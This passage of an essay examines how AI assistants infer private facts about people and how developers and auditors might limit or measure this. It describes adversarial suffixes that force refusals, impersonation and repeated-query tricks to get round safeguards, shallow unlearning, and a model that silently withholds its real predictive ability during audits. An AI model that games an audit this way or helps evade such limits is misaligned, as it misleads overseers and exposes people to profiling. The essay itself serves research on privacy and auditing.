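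That word seems too strong. Differential privacy prevents a real harm by making it hard to extract someone's secrets from a trained model, and many companies would collect the data even without it. But Mühlhoff is right that a company could fully satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still predict Nora's resignation.

### Unlearning a named person

Developers can also try to remove information about a person after training. They can collect texts about the person and train the model to assign those texts a lower probability, while training it on other material so that it keeps its general abilities. Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request would cost far too much.

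Removing a person from a model is harder than removing a single fact. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) explains that most methods target specific facts or expressions, whereas entity-level unlearning tries to erase everything a model has learned about someone, however a user words the question. The paper's method takes facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, selects the most useful ones and edits them together. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that removing the influence of the Harry Potter books isn't enough to remove the concept of Harry Potter, because the model doesn't store it in one place.

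Training can also appear to have removed information that a model still holds. A model that no longer answers "Where does Nora work?" might still name the hospital if someone asks where to send her flowers. *ShadowBench* (2026) calls this kind of result an "illusion of forgetting", and *PrivUn* (2026), on unlearning private data, calls it "shallow forgetting". *PrivUn* cites a paper on how unlearning can fail when someone compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely.

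Even perfect unlearning wouldn't affect the forecast in Nora's file. She isn't famous, so the model probably learned nothing about her in training and gets the relevant facts from her messages. Some researchers deliberately preserve a model's ability to use such facts, as in "Forget to know, remember to use", which the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes. Unlearning can protect a politician whose old scandals are in the training data, but a model that has forgotten the politician could still predict many of her votes from her party.

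### Changing the model's picture of its user

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as whether the user is a beginner. If h is the list of activations and v is that direction, with length 1, they can erase the trait by replacing h with

h − (h · v)v

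This subtracts the part of h that points along v. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to h, which makes the model respond as though the user had more or less of the trait.

In principle, a developer could find a direction in the model's activations that represents "about to resign" and erase it while the assistant reads Nora's messages. But the activations would still represent that she is tired, has updated her CV and has asked about notice periods, and later stages of the model could infer from these that she is about to resign. Erasing those clues as well would make the assistant worse at helping her with the CV.

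A model that hides its profile of Nora still has that profile. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* points out that an assistant's choices can reveal what it has inferred about its user even if it never displays the profile. If Nora's assistant starts recommending flats near another hospital, her husband might guess why.

Another approach is to let Nora see and change her profile. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) contrasts the hidden profiles that platforms keep with a "user-controlled intent layer", in which people state their priorities and boundaries. Nora could write that the assistant may use her shift pattern to plan journeys but not to draw conclusions about her career. This would give her more control without the assistant losing any useful information. But it depends on the assistant following her instructions, and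 she would have to anticipate the forecasts she wants to forbid.

### Declining to profile people

Developers already train models to decline some requests, such as those for help building bombs. Requests to profile someone are harder to recognise, because asking a model to guess a writer's age looks harmless. According to Yan and colleagues, models generally don't refuse such requests.

They also tested what happens when a model does refuse. They added a short string of words to the end of a person's text, leaving the rest unchanged. They then replaced parts of that string at random, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 54% to 2%, or to 14% if an attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses.

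This works well while the added words remain, but anyone can restore the original accuracy by deleting them. Finding which words to add also requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use this method with GPT-4o or Gemini.

One model, Qwen 2.5, tended to give its guess even after starting to refuse, so the researchers searched for words that would make it give a wrong answer instead. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 10%. This is a risky way to protect people. If a model is wrong about a yes-or-no fact 90% of the time, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and be right 90% of the time, and others will believe something false about the person.

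AI companies also publish rules about profiling. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also ban classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes". Their bans on inferring emotions at work or in education and on predicting crimes solely from someone's traits or profile closely resemble the EU's. The hospital would probably break these rules if it used OpenAI's models to rank nurses by how likely they were to leave. The ban on classifying people has no exception for consent, so, read literally, it could stop Nora from asking what her own messages reveal about her.

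Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depends more on purpose and consent. Among other things, it forbids:

- tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications or online activities, including by analysing data collected earlier;
- scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent;
- compiling dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone.

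The policy exempts analysis that people have agreed to. A secret forecast based on Nora's messages would probably break the rule on tracking, but it is less clear whether a forecast based on her shift swaps would. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* is stricter about agents. Users may not have agents analyse personal information to build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances".

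Those policies govern what customers may do, while the rules that companies train their models to follow contain less about inference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires that the assistant "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people". Its examples include a mayor's personal phone number and employees' home addresses, but no forecasts. Under another rule, the assistant may analyse text that a user supplies and should assume that the user has permission to share it. The assistant could therefore summarise a file of Nora's messages for her manager, though the rule limits its output to what is in the text. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the privacy rule.

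According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the constitution that guides Claude's training lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may need to weigh. This leaves more to the model's judgement than a list of forbidden requests would.

None of these rules requires a model to be less accurate, and most of them don't restrict what the AI company itself may predict. OpenAI's privacy policy is an exception. In a version recorded in March 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, the company says it doesn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about consumers. That statement doesn't cover inferences from ordinary data, such as login times.

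### Blurring the answers

A developer can still make the answer less precise after a model has made a forecast, for example by giving only the average for the person's group. This removes any accuracy gained from details specific to that person.

Giving a range or a category removes much less. Suppose the assistant estimates that six of the hospital's nurses each have a 50% chance of leaving but describes them only as "more likely than average" to leave. The hospital still learns which six nurses to stop training.

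The developer could also add noise. For a yes-or-no question, the assistant can report its real forecast with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite one otherwise. With an ε of 1, it reports its real forecast 73% of the time. This method satisfies differential privacy for the answer itself, so it limits how much anyone can learn about Nora from one answer.

This noise makes predictions much less accurate. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people say yes, and a system that reads their messages predicts 84 of the 100 answers correctly. With the noise, it predicts only 66 correctly on average (0.73 × 84 + 0.27 × 16), fewer than the 70 it would get by guessing yes for everyone. The group average would be more useful and reveal nothing about the individual.

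Noise also fails if people can repeat the question. If the assistant adds fresh noise each time, a manager who asks nine times and takes the majority answer will get the assistant's real forecast about 93% of the time. The developer can prevent this by storing the first noisy answer and repeating it, but the manager might then get around that with related questions, such as whether Nora will be on the ward in July or whether she needs a place on the autumn course.

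These methods are at least easy to apply selectively, since the developer can give Nora a precise answer and the hospital a less precise one. Changing the model itself would affect both answers, along with everything else the assistant does for Nora.

### Predicting and understanding

Suppose Nora is practising drug calculations and writes that 0.5 milligrams is 50 micrograms, when it is 500. A good tutor would notice that she may be multiplying by 100 instead of 1,000, and would test this by predicting that she will turn 0.25 milligrams into 25 micrograms. If she does, the tutor knows what to explain.

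This is a person-level prediction, and it is useful because of its individual lift. If most students get such questions wrong by dividing when they should multiply, a tutor limited to the population baseline would explain division to Nora, who doesn't need it.

Comforting someone also requires predicting what that person wants. After a parent's death, some people want practical help with the funeral, while others want to talk. If Nora's mother has just died and an assistant can't tell which Nora would prefer, it may hurt her with a reply that would have suited somebody else.

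AI companies want their models to make some sensitive inferences. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to recognise a possible risk of suicide, although the user hasn't mentioned it, and says that only recommending hardware stores would be a violation. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. A general penalty for inferring private facts would work against this training.

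Yan and colleagues also argue that developers can't weaken the reasoning that lets a model infer personal attributes without making the model less useful. Their own methods change what people post rather than the model that reads it, so their results don't show how much worse a model would get at teaching or comforting people if developers trained it to predict individuals less well.

But the skills don't overlap completely. The tutor needs to predict Nora's next calculation from her last few, while the forecast of her resignation combines months of messages, calendar entries and searches. A system could do the first task without keeping the data for the second. Assistants are also useful without predicting individuals well in general. Many people found GPT-4.1 helpful, even though in the Columbia mega-study, giving it 500 of a person's answers barely improved its predictions of that person's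 reactions to unfamiliar material.

A developer might remove some individual lift, for example by limiting forecasts of major life decisions, without making the assistant noticeably less helpful. This would be hard to do by training alone. A model that can tell from one conversation that Nora is exhausted can also see it across a hundred, and needs only a few more inferences to predict that she will resign. If the developer penalises the final forecast, the model may just learn not to give it, so the developer would need to test whether the model could still make it.

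### Sparing the user who consents

A limit could instead depend on who is asking about whom. The assistant would make forecasts about Nora as accurately as it could when she asked for them, but would decline when her manager asked. This fits Anthropic's exemption for analysis that people have agreed to.

The manager could try to get around the limit by pasting in Nora's messages and pretending to be her. OpenAI faced the same problem with political persuasion. Under its *Model Spec*, the assistant should not tailor political arguments to a user even if the user asks, because people could otherwise pretend to be someone they want to manipulate. A developer could reduce this risk by offering the most detailed forecasts only in the account that holds the person's data, so the manager would have to break into Nora's account to get them.

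A complete ban on predicting absent people would also make the assistant much less helpful to Nora. If she asks how to tell her manager that she is leaving, a good answer has to anticipate his reaction. If she asks why Maya hasn't replied for a week, the assistant has to think about what Maya might be feeling. People often ask their friends such questions, and few would say the friends should refuse to answer.

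A narrower limit would let the assistant reason from what a user tells it about someone else, but not search for more data about that person, combine it into a profile or store a forecast. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that profiling people from messy, unstructured data used to take too much expertise and effort to be practical on a large scale. This limit would keep such profiling difficult while still allowing ordinary advice.

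Under this limit, Maya's assistant could remind her that Nora never repaid her last four loans and ask whether she could afford to lose $2,000, but it couldn't combine years of messages with Nora's debt records and report a 92% chance that she won't repay. Maya would lose a reliable estimate. The limit would also need exceptions for cases like the hospital's suicide alerts.

Agreeing to use an assistant doesn't mean agreeing to every forecast it could make. A limit that protected only people outside the conversation would have allowed Nora's assistant to predict her resignation in March, because she was its user. To prevent that, the assistant would have to wait until she asked for a forecast about her career.

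Training the assistant to decline the hospital's requests doesn't stop the company that runs it from changing its instructions or giving Nora's messages to a different model. Nora would be much safer if her messages stayed on her own device, or if the company stored them in encrypted form and only she had the key.

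## Auditing how well a model predicts individuals

If the company that runs Nora's assistant announces that it has trained the model to predict individuals less well, an auditor can check this only by giving the model real people's records and counting how often it is right about them. Asking the model is not enough, and neither is noticing that it won't forecast a resignation.

Researchers who build digital twins already do most of this, but they usually hope for a high score, whereas the company would want a low one. Underestimating a twin deprives the researcher of a useful tool, but if an auditor underestimates a model, the public is told that it can't do something it can.

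### The procedure

An audit could work like this:

1. The auditor recruits people who agree to take part.
2. They hand over the kind of data the model would have in real use, such as messages, calendars and searches, along with a few demographic facts.
3. The auditor holds back the later part. If the records run to June, the model might see everything up to March.
4. The model predicts the held-back answers or acts, first from the demographic facts alone and then from the full record.
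5. The participants answer the same questions again some time later, which gives their test-retest consistency.
6. The auditor compares the model's accuracy with the population baseline and with that consistency.

Testing a model on past acts keeps participants from changing their behavior to defy its predictions, as they might if they knew it was predicting their next three months.

The fifth step works for opinions but not for most acts that matter, such as Nora resigning from her job, because they can't be repeated. For these acts, the auditor can score the model's probabilities and measure how much better they do than assigning everyone the group's average rate.

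### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests 1,000 people on 40 held-back questions each, with these results:

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts alone | 73% |
| Full personal record | 78% |
| The same people's own earlier answers | 85% |

The model's individual lift is 78 − 73 = 5 percentage points. If people's own consistency is the practical ceiling, the most it could have gained is 85 − 73 = 12 points, so it gained 42% of what was attainable.

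If a rule limited models to 20% of the attainable lift, the highest permitted accuracy would be 73 + 0.2 × 12 = 75.4%, and this model would fail. A model exactly at the limit would get about one more answer right in every 42 questions than the demographic facts allow.

The auditor needs many participants to enforce such a narrow limit. If individual lifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, an audit of 100 people measures the average lift to within about 2 points. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 0.6 points.

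The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three language models predict 340 Americans' answers to two questions about vaccines from six demographic facts. An ordinary statistical model given the same facts agreed more closely with the real answers in four of six comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. An auditor who uses the language model's own demographic predictions as the baseline may therefore set it too low. If a statistical model could reach 75% in the invented audit, the lift would be only 3 of 10 attainable points, or 30%.

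A company that wants to pass the audit has the opposite temptation, to add Nora's postcode, employer and job title to the "demographic" facts until they describe hardly anyone but her. Her messages would then seem to improve the predictions less. The auditor should therefore settle the list of facts before testing.

The ceiling also depends on how much time passes before people are questioned again. Twin studies typically wait about two weeks, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses consistency figures from General Social Survey respondents questioned two years apart, and people change their minds more over two years. If consistency fell from 85% to 79% in the invented audit, the same 5 points would be 83% of what was attainable. To audit a forecast three months ahead, auditors need to question people again after about three months.

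### People whom the average hides

Suppose the company retrains its model, and the new version gets exactly 75.4% of its predictions right. It might be about that accurate for everybody, or it might be right 98% of the time for 50 of the 1,000 people and about 74.2% of the time for the other 950 (0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 74.2 ≈ 75.4). In the second case, the limit doesn't protect those 50 people. An audit should therefore report both the average accuracy and how many people the model predicts almost perfectly.

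If the auditor asks too few questions, some people will seem highly predictable by luck. A model that is 75% accurate for every person would answer all ten of ten questions correctly for about 56 of 1,000 people. With 40 questions, it would get 38 or more right for only about one person in 1,000. The auditor can also retest the model with new questions about the people it predicted best, since it is unlikely to repeat high scores that were due to luck.

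Each person's score also needs its own baseline. If Ben holds all the usual opinions for a man of his age and region, a model might predict 95% of his answers from demographic facts alone.

A model's accuracy for people at the extremes of a trait can be hard to interpret. Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in personality questionnaires based on users' Facebook posts. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a population distribution. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and only 0.2 for the most open quarter.

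GPT-4's apparent accuracy for the most open users could come from rating nearly everyone as very open, since the typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness. Even without any posts, its average error was only 0.58. Before concluding that a model can predict certain people well from their records, the auditor should run it again without those records.

### How an audit can mislead

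A model's training data may include the test used to audit it. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The twins may have been repeating findings from the psychology literature.

Knowledge from training can also lower a model's score. One question in the Twin-2K-500 survey asks people to estimate the number of African countries. Zhang and Ma found that Qwen 2.5 Max, which was supposed to predict each person's guess, gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. An auditor can't tell from this result whether the model could have predicted the guesses with a better prompt.

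The problem is worse if the training data includes the participants' own answers. Twin-2K-500 is public, and people have downloaded it about 15,000 times, so newer models may have been trained on the answers they are supposed to predict. Peng and colleagues avoided this by inviting the original participants back for new studies. Other researchers can't do the same because the team protects the participants' privacy by withholding the identifiers needed to contact them. An auditor would probably have to recruit new participants and keep their answers private.

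Test questions can also be too similar to the data the model receives. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* that the interviews used to build Park and colleagues' twins covered many of the same subjects as the test questions, such as politics and family. They instead interviewed homeowners about windows and doors, then had twins predict their reactions to adverts, mailers and marketing claims that the interviews hadn't mentioned. The twins' predictions were still better than those based on demographic facts alone. Adding each person's response to one similar task improved the predicted ratings.

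Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the model a random 80% of their German survey questions and kept the rest for the test. They removed near-duplicates, but a random split still leaves questions about the same job or household in both sets.

An auditor, though, should exclude only questions whose answers are already in the record, and should report results for close and distant questions separately. Removing every close question would be a mistake, because Nora's assistant does have messages about her job, and a forecast of her resignation would rely on them.

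A model can do well on some scores mainly by knowing what is typical. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used language models to imitate 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, giving the models facts about each person's background and values. They then estimated the typical answer for people with the same profile. The models' answers matched this typical answer more closely than real people's answers did, with a correlation of 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people. The correlation with the particular person's answers was lower, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

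Easy questions can hide how much personal data improves a model's predictions. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, one model scored 65 to 66% with no personal data and 76.2% with the full record. On the easiest third of the questions, it scored 88 to 91% whether it had a few demographic facts or everything. The full record added 2.2 points there, compared with 8.6 points on the hardest third. A company could therefore make a model look harmless by filling the audit with questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

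An auditor can test whether a model's predictions are specific to individuals by swapping them between people of similar age, sex and background. If the model's score hardly falls, the predictions contained little about anyone in particular. Wang and colleagues note that researchers could reassign digital twins' answers at random and still find the same average effects.

A low score may also mean that the auditor prompted the model poorly. Huang and Lee got closer agreement on one of their vaccine questions by listing party identification first and formatting the profile like a formal survey record. The gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues gained about 1.2 points by reorganising people's survey histories, and even that is half of the 2.4 points that the invented limit allows.

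The auditor has to try many prompts and ways of arranging the data, and probably also train the model further on data from other participants. Reporting the best of many results would exaggerate the model's ability, because some methods do well by chance. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the method on half the participants and measuring accuracy on the other half.

### A model that can predict but declines

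Suppose a model declines 40% of the auditor's questions and answers 78% of the rest correctly. If the auditor counts refusals as wrong answers, the model's measured accuracy is only 47%, far below the demographic baseline, even though refusing has not made the answers it gives any less accurate. For this reason, *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether 13 audio models can infer private facts from voice recordings, reports the refusal rate separately from accuracy.

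Counting refusals won't reveal that a model is holding back if, instead of refusing, it gives the group average without saying so. In the hypothetical audit, such a model would score 73% and appear to have no individual lift, even if it could have scored 78%. To detect this, the auditor would need access to a version that wasn't trained to hold back, or permission to retrain the model and see whether its accuracy quickly recovers.

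A capacity audit measures how well a system could predict people if someone tried hard to make it, while a conduct audit examines what the system does when someone asks for a prediction. In a conduct audit, the assistant would respond to Nora, her manager and a stranger pretending to be Nora, and the auditor would record whether it gave a forecast, a group average or a refusal. The auditor could use fictional nurses, since the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't matter.

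*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests.

A system can pass either audit and fail the other. A weak model might readily tell Nora's manager that she is about to leave, even though its forecast is little better than a guess. A strong model might refuse him every time, but only until the company changes its instructions. Auditors therefore need to audit conduct to learn what her manager can get from the assistant today, and capacity to learn about the power over Nora that the company has but isn't using.

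An audit should measure how well the whole system predicts individuals. Testing the model without its saved notes, search tools or access to old messages could make it look much less capable than the assistant Nora uses. Each major update would require another audit. If anyone can download the model, the auditor should also assume that some users will train it further.

### Predicting people to protect them

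To show that a model can't predict individuals well, an auditor has to try to predict them as accurately as possible. The hypothetical audit would make 80 predictions about each of 1,000 people, 40 from the demographic facts and 40 from the full record, for a total of 80,000. Anyone who thinks making such predictions is wrong in itself may object to the audit, even though it is meant to help prevent them.

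Consent removes much of the difficulty. Nora didn't know her assistant was forecasting her career, but participants in an audit would know what the auditor was going to predict and could refuse. The auditor could also use a program that compares each prediction with the real answer, keeps the person's total score under a code number and deletes the prediction before anyone reads it.

But participants' message histories also include what other people wrote. If Nora volunteered, the model would read six years of Maya's messages to her without Maya's consent. The auditor could delete those messages, but then the test would underestimate how well an assistant that normally reads both sides of a conversation can predict Nora. Asking Nora's most frequent contacts for permission would be fairer, but it would take longer and some would refuse.

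A good audit also reveals how to predict people well. Peng and colleagues published their data and code partly so that others could build better digital twins. An auditor who wanted to limit prediction could publish the scores and the general method but keep the best prompts, the retrained models and the records private. That would make the result harder for other researchers to check, so at least one independent team should have access to the private material under the same restrictions.

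### Who could run an audit

The developer is technically best placed to run an audit, because it has the model without its safeguards and can retrain it. It also has the most to gain from a low score. University researchers are more independent, and a simple study isn't expensive. Deng and colleagues paid participants $10 for an interview of about half an hour, and estimated the market cost of 150 interviews with an AI interviewer at about $5,000. But collecting years of private messages would cost far more, and researchers outside the company usually can't test the model without its safeguards.

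The organisations with the best data may not be allowed to run closed commercial models on it. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German survey under a licence from the institute that runs it. The licence ruled out such models, so they ran downloadable ones on their own hardware. A regulator or an independent institute could get around this by requiring a model's developer to install it on a secure computer, where the developer couldn't see the participants' data and the auditor couldn't copy the model.

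Participants should know which records the auditor will use, what kinds of answers or acts the model will predict, who will see the results and when the auditor will delete the data. The company should have to agree not to train on the data. Participants should be able to withdraw, and to choose whether they want to learn how predictable they are.

Such promises are hard to keep once copies of the data spread, as happened with the dataset that Di Cursi and colleagues used. Many Facebook users had volunteered their posts and personality scores for research through an app called myPersonality. The dataset's creators withdrew it in about 2018 over privacy concerns, but part of it is still on public websites. The 2026 study used posts by 125 of the Facebook users.

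Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. People willing to hand over six years of messages are probably less guarded than average and may have left more evidence about themselves, so an audit could overestimate how well the model predicts people who reveal little. Higher payments would attract a wider range of participants, but they could also persuade people short of money to hand over records they would rather keep private. The hospital shouldn't recruit its own nurses. Nora, for example, might take part only because she worries about how her manager would react if she refused.
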